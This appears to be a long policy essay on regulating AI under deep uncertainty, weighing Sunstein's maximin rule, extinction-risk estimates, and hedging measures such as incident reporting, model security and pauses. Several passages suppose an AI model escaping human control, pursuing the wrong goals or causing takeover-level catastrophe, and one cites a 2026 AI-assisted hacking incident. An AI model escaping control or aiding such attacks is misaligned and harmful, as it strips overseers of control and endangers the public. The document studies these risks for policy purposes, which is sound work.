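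Gardiner also requires the threat to be credible, so that a regulator can ignore fantasies. An official who dismisses an alien invasion but takes an AI takeover seriously has to make a rough judgement that the takeover is more likely. This doesn't require reliable probabilities, since someone can be confident that a danger is not negligible without knowing whether its chance is 1 percent or 30 percent. But much of the disagreement over AI and extinction is about whether the danger is credible at all, which maximin can't settle.

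### Four objections and Sunstein's verdicts

Sunstein discusses four objections to using maximin under Knightian uncertainty. The first, which he finds the weakest, is that the argument is trivial, because anyone would pay a dollar to remove an unquantifiable danger of catastrophe. Sunstein agrees that the rule is obvious when precaution requires giving up almost nothing, but says real disputes are rarely like that. Eliminating the worst outcomes of AI would also eliminate extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. To apply maximin in such cases, a defender has to drop Rawls's condition that the chooser cares little about the gains, and Sunstein doubts that this is justified.

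Economists complained that Rawls's maximin rule makes sense only for people with infinite risk aversion, who would give up any gain to avoid the slightest chance of the worst outcome. Suppose one option has a 99.9999 percent chance of great wealth and a tiny chance of a terrible outcome. The other has a 60 percent chance of a very bad outcome and a 40 percent chance of one just short of terrible. Maximin selects the second, which is absurd. Sunstein rejects this objection because the example supplies probabilities and the rule is meant for cases without them. He concedes that the objection has some force when officials can place the probability within a narrow range, such as a 0.02 to 0.05 percent chance of disaster.

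Sunstein thinks some economists, including Milton Friedman, were wrong to deny that Knightian uncertainty exists. They argued that people's choices reveal the probabilities they assign, so there is always a number to use. Sunstein replies that an observer could also infer probabilities from his two Labradors' choices about cars and strangers, but the dogs still don't know the odds. He sees no basis for saying whether the chance that AI will cause horrific harm within 50 years is 10, 20, 40 or 60 percent.

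The objection Sunstein takes most seriously is that pure Knightian uncertainty is rare. Regulators can usually put limits on a probability, such as above 1 percent and below 5 percent, and then the argument for maximin no longer applies directly. Sunstein accepts this, but says that exotic cases do arise and that some exist now. He suggests that regulators may face such uncertainty with a new technology, but does not prove that they face it with AI.

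*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that worst-case reasoning is better justified by risk-avoidance, the idea that worse outcomes deserve more attention even when their probabilities are known. A government that accepted this could favour caution about AI without first showing that it faces one of the rare cases in which nobody can estimate the odds. It would still have to decide how much extra attention the worst outcomes deserve.

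### What maximin gives up

Sunstein recommends that we ask, before following maximin, how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes and what we would lose by following the rule. He illustrates these questions with two options whose probabilities are unknown.

| | Best outcome | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|
| First option | 10 | −5 |
| Second option | 15 | −6 |

Maximin selects the first option because −5 is better than −6, giving up 5 points in the best case to gain 1 in the worst. If the numbers measure how much the outcomes matter, we can work out how pessimistic someone would have to be to agree. Let *p* be the chance of the worst outcome, assumed equal for both options. The first option is then worth 10 − 15*p* on average and the second is worth 15 − 21*p*, so the first is better only if *p* is above 5/6, or about 83 percent.

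But the difference between −5 and −6 might be a matter of life and death, and then −6 would be the wrong score. If the worst outcome of the second option is −1,000 instead, the first option is better whenever *p* is above 0.5 percent, and maximin looks much more attractive. We still don't know *p*, but it is much easier to believe that it is above 0.5 percent than above 83 percent. This is why Sunstein thinks people can make a crude comparison of costs and benefits without probabilities, as long as they can say roughly how much worse one outcome is than another.

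Maximin also does badly when there are many dangers. Sunstein imagines a society that faces 10, 20 or 1,000 potentially catastrophic hazards of unknown probability, and as many others that are bad or extremely bad, with known probabilities of up to 90 percent. All are expensive to remove. If the society has $100 billion and removing each of ten catastrophic hazards costs $10 billion, it follows maximin by spending everything on those ten. It then has no money to stop an epidemic that has a 90 percent chance of killing 50,000 people, even though the ten catastrophes might never have happened.

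Under strict maximin, removing one possible catastrophe also counts as no improvement if an equally bad one remains. A society that removes nine of ten possible causes of extinction has greatly improved its prospects, but its worst outcome is still extinction. The same problem arises with a ban on more capable AI if secret projects could still cause human extinction. The worst outcome is then the same with or without the ban, so maximin gives no reason to prefer either option.

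Sunstein thinks maximin makes most sense when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's, neither option offers hugely greater gains, and following the rule doesn't involve extremely large losses. He doesn't claim that rationality requires or forbids it, and he says officials have to use judgement in the hardest cases. He concludes that when a genuine catastrophe has an unknown probability and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, "it is reasonable to take strong protective measures", and he includes AI among his examples. He doesn't say that such measures are obligatory or that they should take the form of a ban.

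### How Sunstein's position changed after 2003

In 2003 Sunstein rejected strong precaution without offering a particular replacement, although he already wanted governments to pay careful attention to unlikely catastrophes. In *Reconstructing the Precautionary Principle* (2005), he added an exception, the "Anti-Catastrophe Principle", under which regulators who cannot assign probabilities to catastrophic risks might do best to follow maximin. Given its date, the exception was not a response to recent AI.

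Sunstein (2006) developed the idea the next year in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, which gave reasons to take special precautions even when the probabilities are known. People sometimes fail to appreciate how large the expected loss from a true catastrophe is, and politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits much later. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein (2006) added that when a harm is irreversible and poorly understood, regulators should pay to keep open the option of preventing it later. He also warned that eliminating the worst case sometimes causes far more serious problems than it solves.

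By 2020 Sunstein was describing maximin as "a terrible idea" for regulation in general, but *Maximin* (Sunstein, 2020) lists four situations in which it is attractive. In two of them, ordinary cost-benefit analysis may already support eliminating the worst case, either because it is very bad and fairly likely or because it is bad enough to outweigh its low probability. The other two are a "fat tail", where very bad outcomes are more likely than merely bad ones, and Knightian uncertainty.

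Sunstein now accepts the worst-case rule for some cases where the probabilities of outcomes are unknown, but he still insists that governments consider the costs and effects of the precaution itself. In the article on Knightian uncertainty, he warns against eliminating the worst case when doing so would impose high risks and costs, remove large benefits or create uncertain risks of its own. In 2003 he accused supporters of strong precaution of ignoring much the same considerations. His tone has since softened, and he ends the article by accepting that we may take too many precautions, which is in tension with his earlier argument that unnecessary precautions can kill people.

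### Whether the benefits of AI are too large to give up

Rawls's condition that the chooser care little about the gains is the hardest of the three to meet for AI. In *Regulating Best-Case Scenarios* (2020), the law professor Arden Rowell argues that governments have learned to plan for catastrophes but neglect "wonders" or "miracles", such as a cure for cancer or the end of mosquito-borne disease. Rowell partly blames loss aversion and cites the Anti-Catastrophe Principle as an example of this neglect. Sunstein accepts the point and says miracles may be a mirror image of worst cases.

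*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues for an international treaty to stop progress towards superintelligent AI. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) sets out what a government would risk by deciding wrongly about such a treaty. Wrongly refusing to sign results in human extinction, while wrongly signing may mean forgoing economic, military, political, scientific and medical benefits and falling behind countries that ignore the treaty. Maximin favours signing if these are the only risks and the treaty would work. But governments and patients clearly care about at least some of the losses from wrongly signing, so Rawls's conditions for using maximin don't hold.

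Supporters of a halt can correctly answer that extinction would destroy the miracles as well, so a late cure is better than extinction. But this doesn't establish how long a delay is worth accepting for an unknown reduction in the danger.

A better reply is that Rawls's condition concerns what a particular measure gives up, which may be only a small part of what AI has to offer. A duty to protect models from theft gives up almost none of the benefits, and a six-month pause gives up roughly six months of them. Gardiner's principle therefore clearly supports the security rule and might support a short pause, but it doesn't support a permanent ban. This leaves the principle open to the objection that it is trivial, because few people need a theory of worst cases to accept a security rule that gives up so little. The measures that people argue about most, such as licences that delay every new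 model by several months, fall between the security rule and the ban, and Rawls's conditions don't settle whether to adopt them.

### Whether extinction estimates can guide policy

Governments would not need maximin if they could trust an estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that no such estimate is reliable enough. Forecasters can try to justify an estimate with past cases, a theory or personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor think all three fail for this risk.

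Insurers estimate the risk of a car crash from the records of similar drivers, but no set of past events is similar to extinction by AI. Scientists can estimate the risk from asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics well enough to extrapolate to large ones. No comparable theory exists for technological progress and government. Estimates of extinction by AI therefore rest on personal judgement, and they vary widely. In a months-long forecasting tournament in 2022, the middle half of AI experts' estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25 to 12 percent, with a median of 3 percent. The median among expert forecasters was 0.38 percent, and a quarter of them gave estimates close to zero.

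A government also can't rely on picking the forecaster with the best record, because someone who greatly exaggerates very small risks can still have an excellent record. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one of them never gives a figure below 1 percent. Under one common scoring method, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95 percent sure that the better forecaster would come out ahead, and under another it would take about a trillion.

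They also argue from legitimacy that a democratic state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Officials who limit the release of open AI models, for example, must give the public a better reason than a guess. They reject restrictions on AI development and want policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and help even if the risk is negligible.

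The law professor Matthew Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, replies that uncertainty does not justify inaction. Governments already regulate climate change, pandemics and genetic modification without precise probabilities. The principle about controversial beliefs would, he says, invalidate a huge number of existing laws. He recommends maximin for AI because most experts in one survey put the chance of extinction or something equivalent at 10 percent or more. He accepts that regulation might still be wrong for other reasons, for example if the likely loss of innovation outweighs the harm prevented.

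Tokson thinks forecasters can estimate the danger by dividing it into parts and multiplying their probabilities. They can judge whether AI will surpass people overall by looking at the areas where it already does, and whether it will pursue the wrong goals by looking at existing systems that have done so. To estimate the chance that such an AI would destroy us, he suggests looking at what happened to other species after humans came to dominate the planet, when extinctions rose to between 100 and 1,000 times their earlier rate.

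This makes the reasoning easier to check but does not make the answer precise. Suppose forecasters put the first probability between 50 and 90 percent, the second between 5 and 50 percent, and the third between 1 and 50 percent. Multiplying the low figures gives 0.025 percent, and multiplying the high ones gives 22.5 percent, 900 times as much. Tokson's 10 percent figure has a similar problem. If a government can rely on it, an ordinary weighing of costs and benefits is possible and maximin is unnecessary. If it can't, the figure is evidence that many experts are worried, but it doesn't establish how worried a government should be.

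Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism of the estimates is more convincing than their policy argument. They write that restrictions on AI development are likely to increase the risk of extinction, but as a reader objected in the comments, they can hardly be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk. Their criticism leaves Rawls's first condition satisfied, so it could even help someone arguing for maximin. Tokson shows that a government may act without a reliable probability, but he doesn't test his recommendation against Rawls's condition about the gains.

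Tokson disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor less about modest rules than about measures that only a substantial chance of catastrophe would justify. Tokson supported SB 1047 as a small step, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept measures that would be worth having even without that chance.

### Replies from 2025 and 2026

Later attempts to calculate the risk have not produced more reliable estimates. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne modeled four ways humanity could survive: technology stops short of dangerous AI, society bans it, the AI turns out to have safe goals, or people can reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. If each has a 50 percent chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed, the chance of destruction is 0.5⁴, or about 6 percent. At 80 percent each, it is about 41 percent.

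Commentators on the model disagree even about the direction of its errors. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, argues that someone with no view should arrive at a higher figure than one might first expect, because of how the four layers are related. *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe* (2025) warns that the method may give too high a figure because it can overlook ways to survive, such as a world with many competing superhuman systems. This disagreement supports Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about using such numbers in policy.

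The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle* (2025) that whether a threshold for precaution is met can depend on whether a government judges one AI release or a series of them. Suppose each new model adds a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe and precaution applies above 5 percent. Each release is far below the threshold and brings large benefits, so the government approves them all. After 52 releases, the combined chance is 1 − 0.999⁵², or just over 5 percent. Vredenburgh sees no neutral way to choose between the two perspectives and expects politicians to take the short-term one. A government could reduce the problem by limiting total risk in advance, but it would then need probabilities it doesn't have.

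*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) compares AI to a pandemic, in which closing borders works best before the disease has spread, when officials know least about it. If AI is like this, it meets Sunstein's requirement that waiting to learn more be imprudent. The comparison fits a model that somebody could steal or publish, because nobody can recall the copies, but it fits less well when a company runs the model on its own computers and can change or withdraw it.

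*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that scientific disagreement about whether AI threatens humanity does not rule out precautionary regulation, and could in theory require it under international law. Bronwyn Howell reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty* (2024). Howell argues that if nobody can foresee what AI will do, rules based on predicted risks cannot prevent the unexpected harms, and so prefers insurance and compensating people afterwards. That approach could work well for a faulty medical chatbot, but not for a catastrophe that bankrupts the insurers or leaves nobody to compensate.

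### How an agency could analyse a catastrophe it cannot quantify

An American agency following Sunstein's advice would need a way to show its reasoning. In *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, the law professor Daniel Farber (2022) found that the official 2003 guidance gave little help. It told agencies to describe several plausible scenarios when they could not assign probabilities, but did not explain how to construct or use those scenarios.

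Farber considers maximin too blunt when precaution is expensive, and suggests a variation called α-maxmin. It gives the worst outcome a weight α between 0 and 1, and gives the best outcome the rest:

score = α × worst outcome + (1 − α) × best outcome.

When α is 1, the formula is ordinary maximin. To use the formula, officials identify the best and worst outcomes that are plausible enough to consider, then decide how pessimistic to be in balancing them.

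Suppose that without a licensing rule the best outcome of AI is worth 100 and the worst −300, while with the rule the best is worth 40 and the worst −200. The rule then scores higher if α is above 0.375, so even a mild optimist might support it. Now suppose AI could produce one of Rowell's miracles, which raises the best outcome to 1,000 without the rule and 400 with it. The rule now scores higher only if α is above about 0.86. These figures are invented, but the example shows that considering the best case can reverse a decision that seemed obvious when officials considered only the worst.

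The weight α works in the formula exactly as a probability of the worst outcome would, so an official who can't defend a probability may find it hard to defend a value for α. Farber considers it an advantage that elected officials have to state this value judgement where legislators and journalists can challenge it, instead of leaving it inside an expert's model. The method is more vulnerable when officials decide which outcomes are plausible enough to consider, because AI companies have a strong incentive to press for an extremely good best case and campaign groups for an extremely bad worst case.

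Farber also recommends robust decision making, a method from the research organisation RAND. Analysts run a computer model of a policy under hundreds or thousands of assumptions about the future, look for the conditions in which the policy fails, redesign it and run the model again. The aim is a policy that does acceptably well in most futures, even if it is not the best in any. Climate researchers already use this method. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that its suitability for frontier AI remains largely untested, and also considers cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to the field. Climate analysts can start from physical models of how emissions affect temperature, but nobody has a comparable model of how a licensing rule affects the chance of losing control of AI.

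All these methods can consider only outcomes that somebody has thought of. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) regard this as the central limitation of current AI risk analysis, and blame it partly on inferring future dangers only from past ones. They propose that analysts systematically invent and refine catastrophic scenarios before anyone tries to quantify them. This should reduce surprises, though a vivid scenario can seem more likely than it is. To put such work into practice, Farber suggests adapting the language that American agencies already use for uncertainty in environmental impact statements, because the agencies and the courts know how to apply it.

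## How hedging against surprise differs from blanket precaution

Analysts who imagine catastrophic scenarios will still miss some. Defenders of precaution therefore reply that if a government can't rule out a surprise from AI, it should prepare for a range of futures instead of forbidding one. For example, a hospital with offline copies of patient records can still treat people after a cyberattack, a software fault or a flood, without having to predict which will happen.

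Keeping those copies is a hedge, meaning a measure of limited cost that reduces losses across many possible futures without requiring a forecast of which will occur. Four tests help to separate a hedge from blanket precaution:

| Test | Offline copies of hospital records | A ban on training more capable AI |
|---|---|---|
| Does the cost have a limit? | Yes, the price of storage and staff time | No, since nobody knows what the next models would be worth |
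| Does it help in many futures? | Yes, after almost any failure of the main system | Only if more capable models would have caused the disaster |
| Is it easy to withdraw? | Yes, the hospital stops making copies | Partly, since research teams may have broken up or moved abroad before a repeal |
| Does it work without naming the threat? | Yes | No, because the ban assumes that the danger comes from new models |

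Many AI measures fall between hedging against surprise and blanket precaution. A fixed six-month pause has a roughly limited downside and ends automatically, but it helps only if new models are the danger and somebody uses the time well. A duty to report serious incidents does better, because the reports are useful whether the cause is a criminal, a faulty product or a model that escapes human control.

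### Anticipation and resilience

The idea of hedging is older than the debate over AI. In March 1979 a nuclear reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania overheated and released radioactive gas. Aaron Wildavsky, the political scientist whose preference for resilience Sunstein later rejected, had recently argued that trying to avoid all risk is the riskiest course, and he stood by this in *Trial Without Error* (1979), a letter to American Scientist. He wrote that people learn by making mistakes, so a society that allows no trial without a guarantee against error will stop learning.

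He described the dispute as a conflict between anticipation and resilience, but he didn't want to abandon anticipation. He wrote that relying on resilience alone would overload a society's ability to respond. In energy policy, he would have guarded against the most likely or most dangerous failures and kept several sources of power, so that the country could cope if one failed.

Wildavsky developed the argument in the 1988 book *Searching for Safety*. Its chapter *Anticipation Versus Resilience* defines anticipation as an effort by a central authority to predict and prevent dangers before they do damage. Resilience is the capacity to cope with unanticipated dangers once they appear. Forbidding the sale of a drug is anticipation, while an industry that can invent new drugs for new diseases provides resilience. Wildavsky thought anticipation was the better strategy only when people know what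 will go wrong, when, how and how badly, and act on that knowledge.

Those conditions almost never hold for a strategic surprise. But they leave out whether a society could recover, and Sunstein made the same complaint about relying on resilience in general. Wildavsky accepted that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, but he relied mainly on wealth, variety and experience, which a society can build up without planning for any disaster. A hedge is more deliberate, because somebody has to choose it and pay for it in advance.

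Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, applied similar reasoning to military planning. The United States had designed armoured vehicles to fight the Soviet Union and then used them in Iraq and Afghanistan, where the Abrams tank burned more fuel than supply lines could easily deliver and roadside bombs threatened vehicles of every kind. In *Driving in the Dark* (2011), Danzig advised planners to keep making predictions but to assume that the long-term ones would fail. He also advised them to delay some design decisions until closer to the time of use, and to prefer equipment that could be adapted to new uses. His model was the B-52 bomber, "essentially a flying box", which has carried weapons its designers could not have imagined, in contrast to the F-22 fighter, which suits one narrow mission.

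Danzig's best example concerns biological attacks. American detectors sampled the air for a fixed list of germs, so an attacker could evade them by altering a germ or making a new one. He proposed testing the blood of police officers and firefighters after their shifts. If many of them showed early signs of infection, officials could use their vehicles' location records to find the contaminated area. Whatever germ an attacker chooses, it has to make people ill, so the system can work without anyone identifying the germ in advance. It therefore does well on the test about naming the threat, although routine blood tests for thousands of people might do badly on cost.

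*Resilience* (2017), by the law professor Gary Marchant and his colleague Yvonne Stevens, turns the idea into a list of legal tools: regular reviews, expiry dates, monitoring after a product goes on sale, recalls, stockpiles, back-up systems and kill switches, which disable a technology that is doing harm. One of their cases shows how a government can make a rule easier to withdraw. In 1990 California required zero-emission cars to make up 2 percent of each large manufacturer's sales in the state by 1998 and 10 percent by 2003. The regulator also promised to review the programme every two years, and it eventually relaxed the targets.

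Marchant and Stevens wanted governments to combine resilience with risk analysis, precaution and legal liability, in proportions that depend on the technology. Their example of a technology best suited to resilience was AI, because they considered the risk of a destructive superintelligence "diffuse and distant". They put experiments that make flu viruses more contagious under precaution, because an escaped virus could cause an irreversible catastrophe. An AI model that helped people design such viruses would belong under both headings, so we can't use their classification to decide how to treat frontier models today, even if it was reasonable in 2017.

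### A worked comparison of waiting, banning and hedging

Suppose a legislature can wait, adopt blanket precaution or adopt a hedge. The table gives the total loss in billions of dollars, including the cost of the measure and any damage it fails to prevent. The "disaster" column describes a world in which AI would cause $1 trillion of damage if the government did nothing. All the figures are invented.

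| Option | Loss without a disaster | Loss with a disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 0 | 1,000 |
| Blanket precaution | 150 | 250 |
| Hedge | 5 | 350 |

Blanket precaution costs $150 billion in lost benefits whatever happens, and prevents all but $100 billion of the damage. The hedge costs only $5 billion but leaves $345 billion of damage. If *p* is the probability of the disaster, the expected losses are

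- waiting: 1,000*p*
- blanket precaution: 150 + 100*p*
- hedge: 5 + 345*p*.

If *p* is the chance of disaster, the hedge does better than waiting when 655*p* is more than 5, which means *p* is above about 0.8 percent. It does better than blanket precaution when 245*p* is less than 145, which means *p* is below about 59 percent. An official who puts the chance of disaster at 2 percent and one who puts it at 50 percent should therefore both choose the hedge. This is the strongest practical argument for hedging against AI risks, since estimates of those risks vary widely.

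A legislature that can't assign any probability could use minimax regret, the rule of choosing the option whose largest shortfall from the best choice in hindsight is smallest. Without a disaster, the best choice would have been waiting, at a loss of 0. With one, it would have been blanket precaution, at a loss of 250. Subtracting these from the losses in each column gives the regrets:

| Option | Regret without a disaster | Regret with a disaster | Largest regret |
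|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 0 | 750 | 750 |
| Blanket precaution | 150 | 0 | 150 |
| Hedge | 5 | 100 | 100 |

Minimax regret therefore favours the hedge. Maximin favours blanket precaution, whose worst loss is 250, compared with 350 for the hedge.

A weakness of minimax regret is that adding an option nobody chooses can change its result. Suppose somebody proposes a stricter ban that loses $240 billion without a disaster and $100 billion with one. The smallest possible loss in a disaster is now $100 billion, so the hedge's largest regret rises to $250 billion, while the original ban's stays at $150 billion. The rule now selects the original ban, although neither the ban nor the hedge has changed. A campaign group could exploit this by adding extreme proposals, so a legislature should not rely on minimax regret alone.

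The case for the hedge also depends on how well it works. Suppose it still costs $5 billion, but the total loss in a disaster is $990 billion instead of $350 billion. The hedge then beats waiting only if the chance of disaster is above a third, and beats blanket precaution only if the chance is below about 16 percent, so it is never the best choice. Its largest regret is $740 billion, so minimax regret also favours blanket precaution.

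At a price of $5 billion, the hedge has the lowest expected loss at some probability of disaster only if it keeps the total loss in a disaster below $975 billion. It has the smallest maximum regret only if it keeps that loss below $400 billion. Supporters of a cheap measure therefore still have to show how much damage it would prevent, and few such measurements exist for AI.

The table treats the decision as final, which slightly understates the case for hedging. A government that hedges can still impose a ban later if the evidence gets worse, as long as the disaster doesn't come too quickly.

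### Three proposals for AI

Three proposals from 2025 and 2026 apply this reasoning to AI. *Radical Optionality* (2026), by the legal researchers Winter and Bullock, recommends that governments avoid heavy regulation for now but build up their ability to regulate. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026), by Arden Rowell and Jonathan Wiener, recommends rules that officials keep updating. Rowell also wants governments to plan for miracles as well as catastrophes. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, the critics of extinction estimates, recommends resilience. The Knight First Amendment Institute published it.

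| | Fund | Require | Avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter and Bullock | Expert staff, government testing institutes and independent evaluators | Public safety plans, confidential reports to government, protection for whistleblowers and eventually audits | Development bans, licences that require proof of safety, and wider emergency powers |
| Rowell and Wiener | Reviews of existing rules and planning for extreme scenarios | Regular updating of rules as officials learn | Relying on prevention alone when people may evade a rule |
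| Narayanan and Kapoor | Research on actual misuse, early warning systems and defences | Transparency, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers and researchers | Licences to build powerful models and bans on models that anyone can download |

Winter and Bullock start from the possibility that within ten years AI will change society as much as the industrial revolution did. They think such a technology would need some government oversight, and that governments need years to hire experts and set up secure ways to share information. A government that waits for clear evidence would have to regulate in a hurry and without enough staff. It might regulate badly, or more harshly than a prepared government would.

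They want these preparations to put almost no burden on companies. For example, they say a reporting rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to send one email each every few months. They also want the US government to write detailed security standards for AI developers, which would be voluntary except for developers seeking federal grants and contracts. If a law applies only to frontier models, they would let an agency update the definition of a frontier model. SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, covered only models that cost over $100 million to train. Within months of the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model, and the final training run for its base model apparently cost less than $6 million.

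The word "radical" in their title refers to public spending. Winter and Bullock want governments to spend an "almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" on these preparations, so their programme as a whole fails the test of bounded cost even if each part passes. They argue that a 5 percent chance of some positive impact would justify the cost a thousand times over. For this to hold for a $10 billion programme, the impact would have to be worth $200 trillion, which is more than the world produces in a year. Better testing might conceivably do that much good by preventing a global catastrophe, but most useful programmes won't. Their argument supports spending much more than governments do now, but not spending without limit, because the same money could also prepare for pandemics or wars.

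Rowell and Wiener, whose paper covers emerging technologies in general, give more attention to how people respond to rules. They list four common features of new technologies: officials know little at first, the technology keeps changing, extremely good or bad outcomes are possible, and people may evade or fight regulation. For the first two, they recommend adaptive regulation, in which officials review a rule at set times and change it as they learn. For the third, they recommend that officials specify the extreme outcomes and use scenarios to plan for them. Danzig also considers scenario planning good practice but warns that it won't prevent surprises.

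When people may react to a rule, Rowell and Wiener would combine prevention with measures for coping with the harm that still occurs. Suppose a filter on AI models at first stops 80 percent of the damage from AI-assisted hacking, but only 40 percent once hackers find ways around it. Suppose also that faster software repairs would halve the damage that gets through. The repairs would reduce damage from 20 to 10 percent of its original level while the filter works well, and from 60 to 30 percent after hackers learn to evade it, so they would prevent three times as much damage after the evasion. The example is invented, but evasion is common. Programmers in Italy got around the 2023 block on ChatGPT within days.

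Adaptive regulation would be hard to carry out in the United States. Marchant and Stevens report that many major rules take six to eight years to complete and about as long to revise. If the length of hacking tasks that AI can complete kept doubling every 4.7 months, it would double about 15 times in six years. An essay in JOLT Digest, a Harvard law publication, suggests that legislators could get around this delay by passing laws now whose provisions take effect automatically, depending on what AI does. That would save time, but the drafters would have to foresee which effects matter. *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance* (2024) supports adaptive rules but acknowledges that they may provide insufficient oversight.

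Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread through society gradually, as electricity did, but they want policies that would help, or at least do no harm, if they are wrong. Their "no regret" policies include protecting institutions such as the free press, building expertise and openness, and developing direct defences such as early warning systems. They also recommend promoting competition, including by releasing models that anyone can download, but concede that this might make a superintelligent AI harder to control.

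By that admission, open release fails the test of helping in many futures. It also fails the test of easy withdrawal, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have copied. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend pursuing it cautiously and being ready to change course, but a government could change course only for future models. Open release is therefore a bet on one view of AI rather than a hedge, though it may still be good policy because it gives defenders and researchers better tools.

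They oppose nonproliferation, their term for attempts to keep powerful AI in few hands. They argue that the knowledge needed to build AI is already widespread, and that a society that relies on restricting access will be unprepared if a model leaks. In a follow-up essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. They would use public money to find and fix flaws in the computer systems of schools, hospitals and power grids. They would also guard against biological attacks by screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, which helps whether or not the attacker uses AI.

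The evidence on hacking from late 2026 partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor. Most of the AI-assisted attacks seen in Britain exploited poor security practice, so paying for better practice should help a great deal. But GPT-6.2 Astra's success against the Zero Energy network is some evidence against their 2025 claim that automated searches for software flaws tend to favour defenders. The claim may hold for a bank that can repair a flaw within hours, but probably not for a school that takes months.

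Their recommendations appeal to some people who reject their view of AI. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that their policy conclusions may be right for the opposite reason: if AI is unlike earlier technologies, it is especially important not to slow down defences while adversaries speed up their attacks. One critic's agreement proves little about the policies, but a hedge should attract support from people with opposing views of AI.

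### Incoherence, cost and capture

Sunstein's argument that strong precaution forbids every option doesn't refute hedging, because a hedge forbids nothing and its supporters accept that they must compare costs with benefits. But a government can't prepare for every surprise, because money spent on one reserve isn't available for another, and some preparations conflict. A remote kill switch is useful if a model starts doing harm, but an attacker could also use it to disable every hospital that depends on the model. Hedging can guide officials only if they have a budget and compare the possible measures with each other.

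The vagueness of "resilience" makes that comparison harder. In *Resilience and robustness*, Capano and Woo (2016) reviewed how researchers use the two terms and concluded that resilience doesn't appear useful for analysing public policy and may be misleading, but that robustness is more promising. Almost any good policy makes a society more resilient in some sense, and Narayanan and Kapoor's list includes both whistleblower protection and fair labour markets. A legislature would do better to set a target that an inspector can check, such as restoring patient records within a day of any failure.

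Hedges can also create the countervailing risks Wiener describes. The 1976 swine flu vaccine, for example, caused nerve disorders. Better defences may also tempt developers to release riskier models, because they expect somebody else to limit the damage. Thirty hedges at $5 billion each would cost $150 billion, as much as blanket precaution in the worked example. If several of them protect against the same damage, their combined benefit will be smaller than the sum of the separate estimates.

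A theoretical model suggests that preparing for harm can't fully replace limits on how quickly people come to depend on a technology, especially in places such as hospitals. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) modelled an economy in which society learns about a new technology's risks over time. They found that it was best for adoption to start slowly and speed up later. The model doesn't show how slowly governments should let AI be adopted.

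A large AI company that wants to keep out competitors has less reason to favour hedges than licences, because hedges cost small developers little. But other businesses can profit from hedges. A programme with an almost unlimited budget would attract security contractors, testing companies and consultants, who would all have a reason to exaggerate the danger and oppose ending the programme. Winter and Bullock note that some leading AI companies have asked for auditing requirements. Those companies may want safer AI, or may expect to pass audits more easily than their rivals.

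AI developers may also prefer hedging because other people pay for most of it. Kapoor and Narayanan consider it an advantage that resilience doesn't impose costs on AI companies. But if a new model makes hacking easier, a hospital has to buy better defences while the developer keeps the revenue from the model. A legislature could correct this by taxing developers to pay for the defences, but it would have to set the tax low enough that the tax didn't itself restrict AI.

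### Disasters that leave no time to recover

Coping measures work only if somebody survives and has time to use them. Suppose an AI-driven attack doubles the number of damaged systems every six hours. The number will have grown 16-fold if officials stop the attack after one day, and 256-fold if they need two. Early warning is therefore very valuable against a fast disaster, but it can't help a government that takes weeks to decide. Danzig reports that when American commanders asked for vehicles that could withstand roadside bombs, the Pentagon took more than two years to act.

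If an AI disaster killed everyone, a stockpile or a back-up system would make no difference. A coping measure would then be like the weakened hedge in the worked example, which was cheap but prevented almost none of the damage. Marchant and Stevens accept that the case for precaution is much stronger when the likely harm is serious and irreversible. In *Risk and resilience for unknown, unquantifiable, systemic, and unlikely/catastrophic threats*, Baum (2015) found resilience and ordinary risk analysis about equally suitable for such threats. So a government can't justify relying on resilience merely by saying that a catastrophe is hard to predict.

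Some hedges prevent harm instead of limiting it afterwards. Protecting frontier models from theft has a limited cost and works against criminals, foreign spies and dishonest employees, and nobody has to predict what a thief would do with the model. It would not stop a developer's own model from escaping human control. Testing and monitoring might warn of that danger, but if the warning came too late, only an earlier restriction would have helped. Supporters of such a restriction have to show that it is worth its drawbacks and the risks it creates, because the general case for hedging doesn't establish this.

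### Choosing what to prepare for

Every hedge relies on some prediction. Danzig's blood tests depend on the prediction that an attacker will try to make people ill, so they would miss an attack on crops. A stockpile of masks helps against an airborne virus but not against contaminated water. Winter and Bullock concede that their programme rests on the predictions that transformative AI may arrive and that it will probably have military as well as civilian uses.

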